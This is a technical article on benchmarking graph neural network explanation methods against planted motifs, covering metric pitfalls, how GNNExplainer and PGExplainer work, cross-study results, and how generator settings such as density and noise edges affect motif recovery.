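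To address the leak, they recommend trying several cut-offs on a test set and choosing the best. This works only if the evaluator scores the explainer on other graphs, and it doesn't help much when every motif is the same size. If every motif is a house, for example, the search will probably give a cut-off near six, and the evaluator will still have learned the motif's size from other copies of it.

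Keeping a fixed percentage avoids the leak. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes, edges or features, whatever the size of the true explanation. But when motifs are small, the highest possible score is low. If a graph has 600 edges and its motif has 6, the explanation keeps 150 edges, so even a perfect ranking would have a Jaccard index of only 0.04. Scores would also differ between graphs with different shares of motif edges, even if the explainer did equally well on all of them.

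An evaluator could also report precision and recall at several cut-offs. Rathee and colleagues take a similar approach when they test how explanations affect a model's output, averaging over cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Tuning an explainer against the planted motif can leak the answer even when the scoring uses no cut-off. In *SEEN*, Cho, Oh and Jeon (2021) improve a node's explanation by adding the explanations of nearby nodes, with two coefficients that control how much each one contributes. They report the best ROC AUC against the planted motif from a grid of coefficient values. One setting on the grid gives the neighbours no weight and reproduces the original explanation, so the best result could never be worse than the original.

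The largest relative gain was on BA-Community, where ROC AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.645. But the choice of coefficients alone could change scores by as much as 0.1, so some of the gains may come from picking the coefficients that scored best against the planted motif. Choosing the coefficients on one generated graph and scoring on another would have settled whether they did.

### Node masks and edge masks

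Some explainers score edges and others score nodes, so comparing them usually requires converting one kind of score to the other, which can change the result. The explainer that found five of the six house edges and the link had a Jaccard index of 0.71 on edges. Those six edges touch all five house nodes and one base node, so its Jaccard index on nodes is 5/6, or 0.83.

Rathee and colleagues turn edge scores into node scores by splitting each edge's score equally between its two ends. If the evaluator adds up these shares, nodes with many edges have an advantage. A base node with 20 edges that each score 0.1 gets 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, so it outranks a roof node with two edges that each score 0.9, which gets 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. Averaging the shares would remove this advantage.

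For one of their gradient baselines, Luo and colleagues score each edge by averaging the scores of the two nodes it joins. This works well for a house motif without noise edges, since a perfect node mask gives 1 to the house edges and 0.5 to the edge linking the house to the rest of the graph. But a noise edge between two nodes of the same house also gets 1, even though it is labeled as wrong in the ground truth.

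Some methods don't return graded scores. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* leaves SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer out of its AUC comparison because they provide no edge weights, and compares important nodes instead. A hard mask gives only one point on a precision-recall curve, so F1 or Jaccard, computed on masks of the same size, is a fairer way to compare it with a soft mask.

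Storing each undirected edge twice, once in each direction, can also distort the score. If an evaluator keeps the top six entries without merging the two directions, those entries may represent only three edges.

### Does the link count?

In the standard tests, the edge linking the house to the base graph counts as wrong. Suppose that in the 600-edge example, an explainer ranks this edge first and the six house edges next. ROC AUC drops only to 0.998, but average precision drops to 0.73.

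That is a large penalty for an edge the model may well use. In BA-Shapes the link gives one eaves node a fourth neighbour, so a model could use it to tell that node from a roof or floor node. An evaluator who doesn't want to decide whether the link is correct can leave it out of the calculation.

### Which nodes to explain

According to Cho and colleagues, the original evaluation uses explanations for only one node per motif, which for a house is one of the two eaves nodes. They explain all five of the house's nodes. The choice makes a modest difference in the results of Himmelhuber and colleagues, where PR AUC is 0.51 for eaves nodes and 0.57 averaged over all five nodes. It could matter more for an explainer that does well on nodes in one position and badly on nodes in another.

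Some graphs have more than one correct explanation. Agarwal and colleagues compare an explainer's mask with every valid ground truth and keep the highest Jaccard index. This is fair to an explainer that finds one of two sufficient motifs. But if a graph has two separate six-edge motifs, an explainer that returns both scores 6/12, or 0.5, unless the evaluator also lists the pair as a valid answer. Each extra valid answer also gives a random mask another chance to match.

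If a graph's label depends on several motifs together, a single mask can't show whether the explainer separated them. For such graphs, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* adds adjusted mutual information, a score from cluster analysis that measures how well two groupings of the same nodes agree, corrected for chance.

### Graphs with no motif

In some datasets, only one class has a planted motif, so graphs in the other class have no obvious correct explanation. For those graphs, ROC AUC and recall are undefined because both divide by the number of motif edges, which is zero. Precision is zero for any mask that marks at least one edge.

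Most evaluators leave out graphs that have no motif. Luo and colleagues score explanations only for the mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, a real dataset, because the others have no explicit motif. Fontanesi and colleagues store an empty mask for a class with no motif and report scores only for classes that have one. Similarly, some node-classification tests explain only motif nodes and leave out the nodes of the base graph.

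Scoring only the graphs that contain a motif keeps the scores well defined, but it hides false alarms. An explainer that confidently highlights some small pattern in every graph is not penalised for doing so in graphs without a motif. One alternative is to expect the explainer to assign roughly equal importance across a motif-free graph, since no part of it is special. That is reasonable if the model predicts "no motif" because it found nothing. But the model may have learned to recognise some feature of the motif-free class, in which case an uneven mask would be correct.

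### Averages and random seeds

An evaluator with many graphs can calculate a ROC AUC for each and average them, as Fontanesi and colleagues do, or pool all the edges and calculate it once. The results can differ substantially. Suppose motif edges score 0.3 and other edges 0.1 in one graph, and motif edges score 0.9 and other edges 0.5 in a second graph of the same size. Each graph has a ROC AUC of 1, but the pooled value is 0.75 because the first graph's motif edges score below the second graph's other edges. Averaging is better for testing whether each explanation ranks motif edges above the other edges in its graph. Pooling also tests whether scores are comparable across graphs.

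Random seeds affect both the model and the explainer. Cho and colleagues trained ten models from different seeds and explained each one, which shows how much the score varies between models. On Tree-Grid, their method raised the average ROC AUC of a simple gradient explainer from 0.814 to 0.866, but the standard deviations across models were 0.112 and 0.136, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A gain of that size on a single trained model could easily be due to chance.

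More seeds can't make up for too few datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues ranked four explainers and a random baseline on 15 datasets built from real molecules, and found that they needed at least seven datasets to rule out a random ranking at the 1% level. The number depends on how much the explainers differ, but the five standard artificial datasets could easily be too few.

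## How well do explanation methods recover planted motifs?

Recovery scores range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same explainer on the same dataset. The two most widely tested methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both look for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. Neither is given the motif's location, so they find the whole motif only if the prediction depends on all of it.

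### How GNNExplainer works

GNNExplainer solves a new optimisation problem for every prediction. Ying and colleagues base it on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leaving node features aside, they look for the subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K_M$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted class, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and $K_M$ is the size limit. Since the trained model is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, and maximising the mutual information means finding the small subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about $Y$.

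A 26-edge graph from BA-2motifs has about 67 million possible sets of edges, so GNNExplainer doesn't try them all. It gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $\theta_e$, converts it to a weight $s_e = \sigma(\theta_e)$ between 0 and 1, and scales the edge by that weight. Gradient descent then minimises a loss of essentially this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(\theta)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_e s_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e H(s_e)$$

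The first term is small if the model still predicts the original class $\hat{y}$ on the masked graph $A \odot \sigma(\theta)$. The second is the size penalty, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

The size penalty can remove parts of the motif from the explanation. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 0.05 per edge, and the model gives "house" a probability of 0.99 with all six house edges and 0.97 with only four of them. Keeping six edges gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31, while keeping four gives 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. GNNExplainer would drop two motif edges and lose a third of its recall, even though it minimised the loss correctly.

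Replacing whole subgraphs with fractional edge weights is also an approximation. Its justification assumes a convex function, and neural networks aren't convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the method often reaches good explanations anyway. The method also requires the model to process graphs with fractional edges, which it never saw in training.

In node classification, explanations tend to be connected, because an edge with no path to the node can't affect its prediction. This doesn't hold for graph classification, where the model pools all the nodes and separate pieces can each contribute.

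GNNExplainer can only remove edges. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a special case of a method that can also add them. For example, a graph may be labelled "cycle" partly because it lacks an edge that would turn it into a house. A mask over existing edges can't show that reason.

### How PGExplainer works

PGExplainer trains a single neural network that scores edges for all predictions. Its inputs are the representations that the trained GNN has already computed for the nodes. In graph classification, the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the score

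$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

where $z_i$ is node $i$'s final representation, $[z_i; z_j]$ joins the two lists of numbers, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi$ is a small ordinary neural network with weights $\Psi$. For node classification, Luo and colleagues add the representation of the node whose label they want to explain, since an edge can matter to one node and not to another.

During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight:

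$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

With $\tau = 1$, an edge that scores 2 gets a weight of 0.88 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and 0.45 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A smaller $\tau$ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. The training objective compares the model's predictions on each original graph $G_i$ with its predictions on $K$ randomly weighted copies:

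$$\min_\Psi\; -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_c P(c \mid G_i)\, \log P\big(c \mid \hat{G}_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The sums run over the predictions to explain, the random copies and the classes. Luo and colleagues also add size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer.

Once trained, the network can explain a new graph without further optimisation, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. Using one network for all the graphs should also help recover planted motifs, because the same house motif recurs in hundreds of graphs while the nodes and edges around it vary.

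Scoring edges with a shared network has two drawbacks. The network gives two edges the same score if they join nodes with matching representations, even if only one edge belongs to the motif. If the network trains badly, every explanation suffers, whereas a failed GNNExplainer run spoils only one.

### The first results

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two baselines on their four node-classification datasets. One baseline used the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each edge. The other used the attention weights of a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each of a node's neighbours. GNNExplainer scored 17.1% higher on average and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid. No score can exceed 1, so the baseline it beat by 43.0% scored at most 0.70.

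Attention was a weak baseline. Its weights don't change with the node whose prediction is being explained, and they come from a separately trained model.

A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer beat every earlier method on all their datasets. Its ROC AUC was up to 13.0% higher than the leading baseline's in node classification and up to 24.7% higher in graph classification. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, that baseline scored at most 0.80 on the graph-classification dataset with the largest gain. They attribute the improvement to PGExplainer's shared network, which learns from many predictions together.

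In both papers, the researchers who developed the new method also ran the competing methods. They generally used one kind of GNN per dataset, so their results can't show whether the ranking would hold for other models.

*GANExplainer* re-ran GNNExplainer and Gem on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Gem trains a network to generate explanations, and the paper's own method adds a second network that tries to tell the explanations from the input graphs. The paper defines "accuracy" as the share of explanations that preserve the model's prediction, not their overlap with the motif.

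| Explainer | BA-Shapes, 6 edges kept | Tree-Cycles, 6 edges kept | Tree-Cycles, 7 edges kept | Tree-Cycles, 10 edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Gem | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GANExplainer | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GNNExplainer may have found most of the cycle edges in Tree-Cycles even though it scored 0.20. An explanation with five of the six edges has a recall of 0.83, but the model could easily change its prediction because the cycle is broken. When explanations could include four more edges, GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than Gem.

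The test set was also small. Every Tree-Cycles score is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests 35 test predictions. GNNExplainer's lead over Gem at ten edges would then amount to a single prediction.

### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much the scores depend on the model. They applied twelve explainers to eight GNN architectures on six datasets:

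| Dataset | Graphs | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | BA graphs, half with a three-by-three grid | Whether there is a grid |
| Grid-House | BA graphs with a grid, a house or both | Whether both are present |
| Stars | Erdős–Rényi graphs with one to four stars | Whether there are one, two, or more stars |
| House-Color | BA graphs with coloured nodes and one to three houses | Whether one house is all blue or all green |
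| BA-Shapes | One BA graph with 80 houses | The node's position in a house, or none |
| Infection | One directed Erdős–Rényi graph with 50 infected nodes | The node's distance from an infected node |

In Grid, the base graphs are smaller when a grid is present, so that both classes have the same average number of nodes. This prevents a model from relying on graph size alone.

Besides GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the twelve methods include six gradient-based ones and four others:

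- SubgraphX searches for connected subgraphs and scores them with approximate Shapley values.
- RG-Explainer uses reinforcement learning to grow a subgraph from a starting node.
- PGM-Explainer randomly changes node features and fits a probabilistic model to the results.
- CAM traces the final layer's output back to individual nodes.

Longa and colleagues explained only training examples that the model classified correctly. They turned edge scores into node scores by averaging the scores of each node's edges, then calculated the ROC AUC against the motif's nodes. They discarded masks in which the highest and lowest scores were almost equal.

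These are some of the results on Grid, where a dash means there was no usable score:

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Cheb | Set2Set | MinCutPool | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.33 | – | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| PGExplainer | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.77 | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.09 | – | 1.00 |
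| Gradient, on edges | 0.95 | – | 0.84 | 0.32 | – | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, on nodes | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

RG-Explainer recovered the grid almost perfectly from three models but scored 0.09 on a fourth, where random guessing would score about 0.5. On that model, it separated the grid from the base quite well but ranked the base higher, so reversing its ranking would give 0.91. PGM-Explainer scored between 0.48 and 0.50 on all four graph-classification datasets, which is no better than guessing.

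Explainer scores depend on the model being explained, as the GCN and Set2Set columns of this table show most clearly. GCN, the graph convolutional network, and Set2Set have the same message-passing layers, layer sizes and training settings on Grid, and differ only in how they combine the nodes into one representation of the graph. GCN averages them, while Set2Set uses a small recurrent network. Both models classified at least 97% of test graphs correctly, but the average score over all twelve explainers was 0.68 for GCN and 0.41 for Set2Set.

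Longa and colleagues ranked the combinations within each dataset and averaged the ranks. These were the leaders for recovering the motif:

| | Graph classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| Best single combination | Gradient on edges, with GraphConv | GradCAM, with GraphSAGE |
| Best explainer on average | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
| Easiest architecture to explain | GCN | GraphSAGE |
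| Hardest architecture to explain | GIN | Cheb |
| Better type of mask | Edges | Nodes |

No row has the same entry in both columns. SubgraphX shows the largest reversal. It was the best explainer on average in graph classification, but scored between 0.48 and 0.51 for every model and class in node classification.

Longa and colleagues were surprised that GIN, the graph isomorphism network, was hard to explain, because its layers are about as simple as GCN's. They suggest that developers mostly designed and tested explainers on GCN. That is plausible, but the models differed in more than architecture. For each architecture, the researchers looked for the simplest network that reached 95% training accuracy, so on Grid the GCN has three layers and the GIN has two. Only the comparison with Set2Set holds the layers fixed.

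GraphSAGE's success on BA-Shapes calls for particular caution. Longa and colleagues describe their version as averaging the neighbours' features, which makes all nodes look alike if they start with the same feature. As expected, GraphSAGE failed to reach 95% on Grid, Grid-House and Stars, which have no informative features. But it reached 100% on BA-Shapes, so either the nodes there had informative features, which would make this a different task from the standard one, or the model didn't simply average.

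### What the rankings hide

The ranking counts only the best-explained class for each combination. On House-Color, PGExplainer scored 0.99 on Set2Set's predictions for green houses and 0.03 for blue ones. The ranking used the 0.99, even though the two classes differ only in colour.

Longa and colleagues attribute such gaps to "laziness", meaning that a model learns to recognise one class and predicts the other by default. If Set2Set learned to detect only green houses, the blue house did not affect its prediction, and a faithful explainer would not highlight it.

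Discarding nearly constant masks also makes the explainers that produce them look better. Scoring those masks as 0.5 instead would lower the average of any explainer that usually scores above that. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer had usable scores for only one of the four architectures.

Some low scores may reflect the choice of ground truth rather than a failure by the explainer. In Grid, all nine grid nodes count as correct, but Longa and colleagues note that a single square is enough to identify the class, because the base graphs contain no squares. If a model relies on one square and an explainer marks exactly those four nodes, the explainer's ROC AUC is only 0.72.

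The Stars dataset has a similar problem. For graphs with three or four stars, the best score of any combination was 0.63. Longa and colleagues then gave the trained models graphs consisting of one, two, three or four separate stars with no base graph. Every model always predicted the "three or four stars" class, so the stars alone were not enough to produce the right prediction, even though the label depends only on their number.

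### Exact Shapley values and the house edge

SubgraphX only approximates Shapley values, so its errors might come from the approximation. *QGShap* removes this source of error by calculating them exactly. A node's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output when it joins a group of other nodes:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

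Here $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the nodes outside group $S$ have their features set to zero. The fraction gives every group size equal weight.

The number of groups of nodes doubles with each extra node, so the test graphs had at most eight nodes. For BA-2motifs, the test checked whether an explainer's two top-ranked nodes were the ends of the "house edge", the one edge that turns a five-node cycle into a house.

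| Explainer | Found the house edge | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| QGShap | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SubgraphX | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| PGExplainer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

QGShap scores perfectly on the house edge, and its Jaccard index of 0.40 is probably the maximum possible. Its explanations concentrate on two of the eight nodes. If both are in the house and all five house nodes count as correct, the index is 2/5. SubgraphX has the same index, which suggests that it also chose two house nodes every time, though not always the right two.

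GNNExplainer's score of 0.50 is much better than chance, since a random pair of nodes in an eight-node graph would match the house edge one time in 28. GNNExplainer also isn't necessarily wrong in the other cases, because a mask-learning method can correctly return the whole house.

PGExplainer's zeros are harder to excuse, because a random pair of nodes would miss a five-node house completely in only 3 of 28 cases. An index of zero on every run suggests that it either returned no usable scores or consistently ranked the base above the house.

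The success of exact Shapley values here has little to do with quantum computing. An eight-node graph has 256 possible groups of nodes, including the empty one, and QGShap runs the model on the other 255 before the quantum step begins. An ordinary computer could then add up the results almost instantly, while the simulated quantum calculation took about 42 hours for BA-2motifs. The quantum method might eventually help with larger graphs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

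### Models that explain themselves

Another approach is to build a model whose output divides exactly among its input nodes. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do this by replacing the ordinary networks inside a GIN with B-cos transforms. Each output of such a transform is

$$f_j(x) = \|x\|\; |\cos(x, w_j)|^B\; \mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x, w_j)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $w_j$ is a weight vector of length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, while a cosine of 0.3 shrinks to 0.09. The network therefore responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights.

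If nodes combine their messages by adding them, the network's output for a given graph equals the input features multiplied by a single matrix. The matrix differs between graphs, but the nodes' contributions always add up exactly to the output. Calculating these contributions takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't require training a separate explainer.

Groß and colleagues regenerated BA-2motifs with a strict mask of the motif's nodes. Because earlier work had found this benchmark unstable, they also tested their model on other kinds of graph. For one of these datasets, they attached a benzene ring carrying two halogen atoms to real molecular structures. The label combines the halogen type with the positions of the two atoms, so a model needs both node features and structure to distinguish all nine classes.

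They compared their B-cos model with an ordinary GIN explained by GNNExplainer or Integrated Gradients, and with GSAT, a GNN that learns which parts of the graph to use as it trains. They report that B-cos explanations matched the planted motifs better than any of these, but that the B-cos model's predictions were slightly less accurate.

The two methods explained different models, so this doesn't show that the B-cos explanations are more faithful than GNNExplainer's. The B-cos network may rely more on the motif than the ordinary GIN does. The comparison with GSAT has another weakness, since Groß and colleagues couldn't reproduce GSAT's published predictive performance on every dataset.

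### Which results hold across studies

GNNExplainer's results on BA-Shapes are the easiest to compare. Himmelhuber and colleagues evaluated its edge scores, while Longa and colleagues first converted them to node scores. The figures below are all ROC AUCs.

| Study and model | Roof | Eaves | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelhuber and colleagues, three-layer GNN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Longa and colleagues, GCN | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
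| Longa and colleagues, GIN | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Longa and colleagues, GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

GNNExplainer beat guessing in every case, but its score for eaves nodes ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. The switch from scoring edges to scoring nodes can't fully explain this range, because the scores vary almost as much within the second study, which used the same scoring throughout. A more likely cause is that the models differ in architecture and depth, and perhaps also in how they recognise an eaves node.

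PGExplainer's record is much less consistent. It was the best method on every dataset in the paper that introduced it. In the study by Longa and colleagues, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 on Grid alone and produced no usable scores on Infection. In *QGShap*, it scored zero. A shared network that sometimes fails to train would explain this pattern, since each failure would affect a whole dataset. It is therefore worth checking that PGExplainer's scores vary between edges before interpreting them.

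No explainer consistently performs best. The papers that introduced GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GANExplainer and B-cos GNNs each reported that their own method was the best overall, and QGShap was first or tied for first in finding the key edge. Longa and colleagues compared explainers on six datasets without introducing one of their own. GradCAM ranked first on both node-classification datasets, and a different method ranked first on each of the other four. A researcher would learn more from testing several explainers on the intended architecture and type of task than from any published ranking.

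## Which generator settings make the motif easier or harder to recover?

A generator setting can lower a recovery score by stopping the model from using the motif, by making the motif harder for the explanation method to find even when the model uses it, or by making the ground-truth mask wrong. Most experiments both change the graphs and retrain the model, so a lower score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

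### Density of the base graph

A random base graph can contain copies of the motif by chance. An explainer that highlights one of these copies gets a lower score, even if the model responds to every copy in the same way.

For an Erdős–Rényi base, the expected number of chance copies follows from a short count. Suppose the graph has $n$ nodes and the motif has $k$ nodes and $e$ edges. There are $n!/(n-k)!$ ways to assign the motif's positions to different nodes. This counts some copies more than once, because a house with its left and right sides swapped is the same house. Dividing by $|\mathrm{Aut}|$, the number of symmetries of the motif, corrects for that. All $e$ edges are present with probability $p^e$, so

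$$\mathbb{E}[\text{chance copies}] = \frac{n!}{(n-k)!\;|\mathrm{Aut}|}\; p^{e}$$

A house has five nodes, six edges and two symmetries (itself and its mirror image). With 100 nodes and $p = 0.05$, this gives

$$\frac{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96}{2} \times 0.05^6 \approx 71$$

At $p = 0.02$, the answer is 0.3. The density fell by a factor of 2.5, but the number of houses fell by a factor of $2.5^6$, or 244. Other motifs respond differently:

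| Motif | Nodes | Edges | Symmetries | Chance copies at p = 0.02 | Chance copies at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Five-node cycle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 | 282 |
| House | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 71 |
| Three-by-three grid | 9 | 12 | 8 | 0.0004 | 21 |

These counts include copies with extra edges between their nodes. Only about 57 of the 71 houses would have exactly six edges among their five nodes.

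At $p = 0.05$, graphs without a planted house contain about 71 houses on average, and graphs with one contain about 72. The standard deviation between graphs is at least eight, so a model can't tell the classes apart by looking for houses. It can succeed only by using some other trace of the planting. At $p = 0.02$ the problem is smaller, but up to 29% of the graphs labelled "no house" still contain one.

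A sparser base graph leaves more nodes with no edges. With 100 nodes, about 14 have no edges at $p = 0.02$, compared with fewer than one at $p = 0.05$. In a graph of this size, a density high enough to keep nearly all nodes connected also produces many houses by chance. A larger graph with the same average number of edges per node contains fewer houses. The expected number drops from 71 with 100 nodes to about 7 with 1,000, because a house has one more edge than it has nodes. The expected number of five-node cycles stays near 300.

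*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) mentions that motifs can arise by chance in the random part of a graph. It proves that the best possible classifier looks for the motifs, assuming that chance produces each motif no more often than the experimenter plants it. A dense base graph violates that assumption if the motif can appear anywhere. The simplest precaution is to search every generated graph for the motif and discard or relabel those with unplanned copies.

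The formula doesn't apply to BA graphs, because their edges aren't independent. With $m = 1$, the base graph is a tree, so it contains no houses or cycles. With a larger $m$, chance copies of the motif gather around the hubs, because hubs have more combinations of edges that could form part of one. In a house, for example, the two nodes where the roof meets the walls each need three edges. There are ten ways to choose three edges at a node with five, and 19,600 ways at a hub with fifty.

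An Erdős–Rényi graph with as many nodes and edges as the base graph of BA-Shapes would contain about 1,500 houses by chance, and the base graph itself should contain even more because of its hubs. The experimenter plants only 80. The model can still classify the nodes because nearly every base node has at least five edges, while most planted nodes have two to four. Chance copies are therefore less of a problem in BA-Shapes than in a graph-classification task where the label is whether the graph contains a house.

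Density may also explain some failures to recover the motif. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that GNNExplainer didn't produce the house, because its explanations mostly emphasised the BA base graph. But Himmelhuber and colleagues recovered at least half of the house edges with the same explainer on BA-Shapes, so a dense base doesn't always make it fail. Neither experiment varied the density.

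### Attachment and noise edges

Attaching the motif to a node with more edges gives an explanation method more wrong edges to choose from. Suppose an eaves node is linked to a base node that has five other edges. Within two steps, the eaves node can receive information through the six house edges, the link and the five base edges, for a total of twelve. If the base node is a hub with fifty other edges, the total is 57. An edge chosen at random from these belongs to the house half the time in the first case and about a tenth of the time in the second.

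Attaching houses to random nodes produces a mix of easy and hard cases, which an average score hides. Reporting scores by the number of edges at the attachment point would show the difference. Houses attached to hubs may also be harder for the model, because messages from a hub mix information from many parts of the base graph.

Noise edges can create a second copy of the motif that overlaps the planted one. In the house from the first section, with roof R, eaves A and B, and floor nodes C and D, a noise edge from A to D creates a second house on the same five nodes, with C as its roof, A and D as its eaves, and R and B as its floor. The two houses share five of their six edges, so an explainer that returns the second house has a precision of 5/6, even though it found the same shape that was planted.

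*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also found that small random edge changes on house graphs replaced 11% to 25% of the edges in an explanation, depending on the explainer, while the prediction stayed correct. Ying and colleagues give only one noise rate for their test graphs, so their results don't show how quickly recovery declines as noise increases. An experimenter could measure that by keeping the base graph and the motifs fixed and adding noise edges a few at a time.

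### Motif shape

A motif is harder to recover in full if the model can predict correctly from only part of it. For example, a two-layer model can tell the roof of a house from its floor by counting edges. Ignoring the edge that links the house to the base graph, both of the roof's neighbours have three edges, while a floor node has one neighbour with three and one with two. The model can't use the floor edge C–D when it classifies the roof, so a faithful explanation of that prediction would leave the edge out and have a recall of at most 5/6.

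*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) reports that on some artificial datasets, GNNs could determine a node's role without knowing every node in its motif, so letting explainers return fewer nodes could improve precision. Vu and Thai designed another dataset in which one neighbour is never enough to reveal a node's role, and some nodes' roles depend on almost everything within two steps. Such a motif makes classification harder, but it also makes the ground-truth mask more accurate, because the model needs most of what the mask contains.

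Shape also affects which explainer does best. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* tested four explainers on signals modelled on gene activity. The graphs had 8 to 12 nodes with one feature each, and the signal was in the feature values rather than in the edges:

- In the "needle" graphs, the label depends on the value at a single node.
- In the "hub" graphs, a central node changes moderately and its neighbours change more strongly.
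- In the "pathway" graphs, five connected nodes rise or fall together.
- In the "cascade" graphs, the signal grows stronger along a chain of five nodes.

The explainers were saliency, which uses the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one; GNNExplainer; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a decomposition method. For the needle, the table gives the share of graphs in which the explainer ranked the right node first. The other rows give the share of total importance assigned to the signal nodes.

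| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Saliency was best when a single node carried the signal, while Integrated Gradients and LRP were best when the signal was spread over several nodes. In the pathway and cascade graphs, five of the twelve nodes carry the signal, so spreading importance evenly over all twelve would score 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer scored only slightly higher.

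GNNExplainer's low scores are consistent with its design, which favours small explanations. In the pathway graphs, it always ranked a signal node highest but assigned only half of the total importance to the pathway.

The advantage of Integrated Gradients may come partly from its formula, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, usually zero. If a model added up the features of all twelve nodes in a pathway graph, the gradient would be the same at every node, and saliency would score 0.42. Integrated Gradients would score higher, even though the model treats every node alike, because it would give more importance to nodes with large values, and those are mostly the signal nodes. The ranking may therefore not carry over to motifs made of edges, where every node has the same feature value.

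### The rule that sets the label

In the simplest tests, one motif determines one label. A generator can instead accept either of two motifs, require a combination, or count copies.

Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs to test the "either" rule. It contains 1,000 graphs with BA bases, and each of its two labels has two motifs of its own. When both of a label's motifs are present, a good explanation needs to return only one of them. To measure this, they define the coverage rate. If $r$ is the number of edges in the largest motif, $T_r$ is the set of the $r$ highest-scoring edges, and $E_i$ is the set of edges in motif $i$, then

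$$\mathrm{CR} = \max_i \frac{|E_i \cap T_r|}{r}$$

Suppose both motifs have six edges. An explainer that ranks all six edges of one motif highest has a coverage rate of 1, while one whose top six edges include three from each motif has a rate of 0.5.

Explainers such as PGExplainer are prone to splitting their chosen edges between motifs. PGExplainer scores each edge with a network that uses only the part of the graph within a few steps of that edge. If the motifs are far apart, the edges of one get the same scores whether or not the other is present, so PGExplainer can't leave one out when the other is already enough. Huang and colleagues propose K-FactExplainer, which trains $k$ such scoring networks and another network that uses the whole graph to weight them.

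| Explainer | Coverage rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 1 | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 3 | 0.712 | 0.789 |

The coverage rate varies sixfold, but ROC AUC barely changes because it depends mostly on the many low-ranked base edges. The label rule is the same in every row, so the improvement from one scoring network to three shows that much of the difficulty comes from the explainer.

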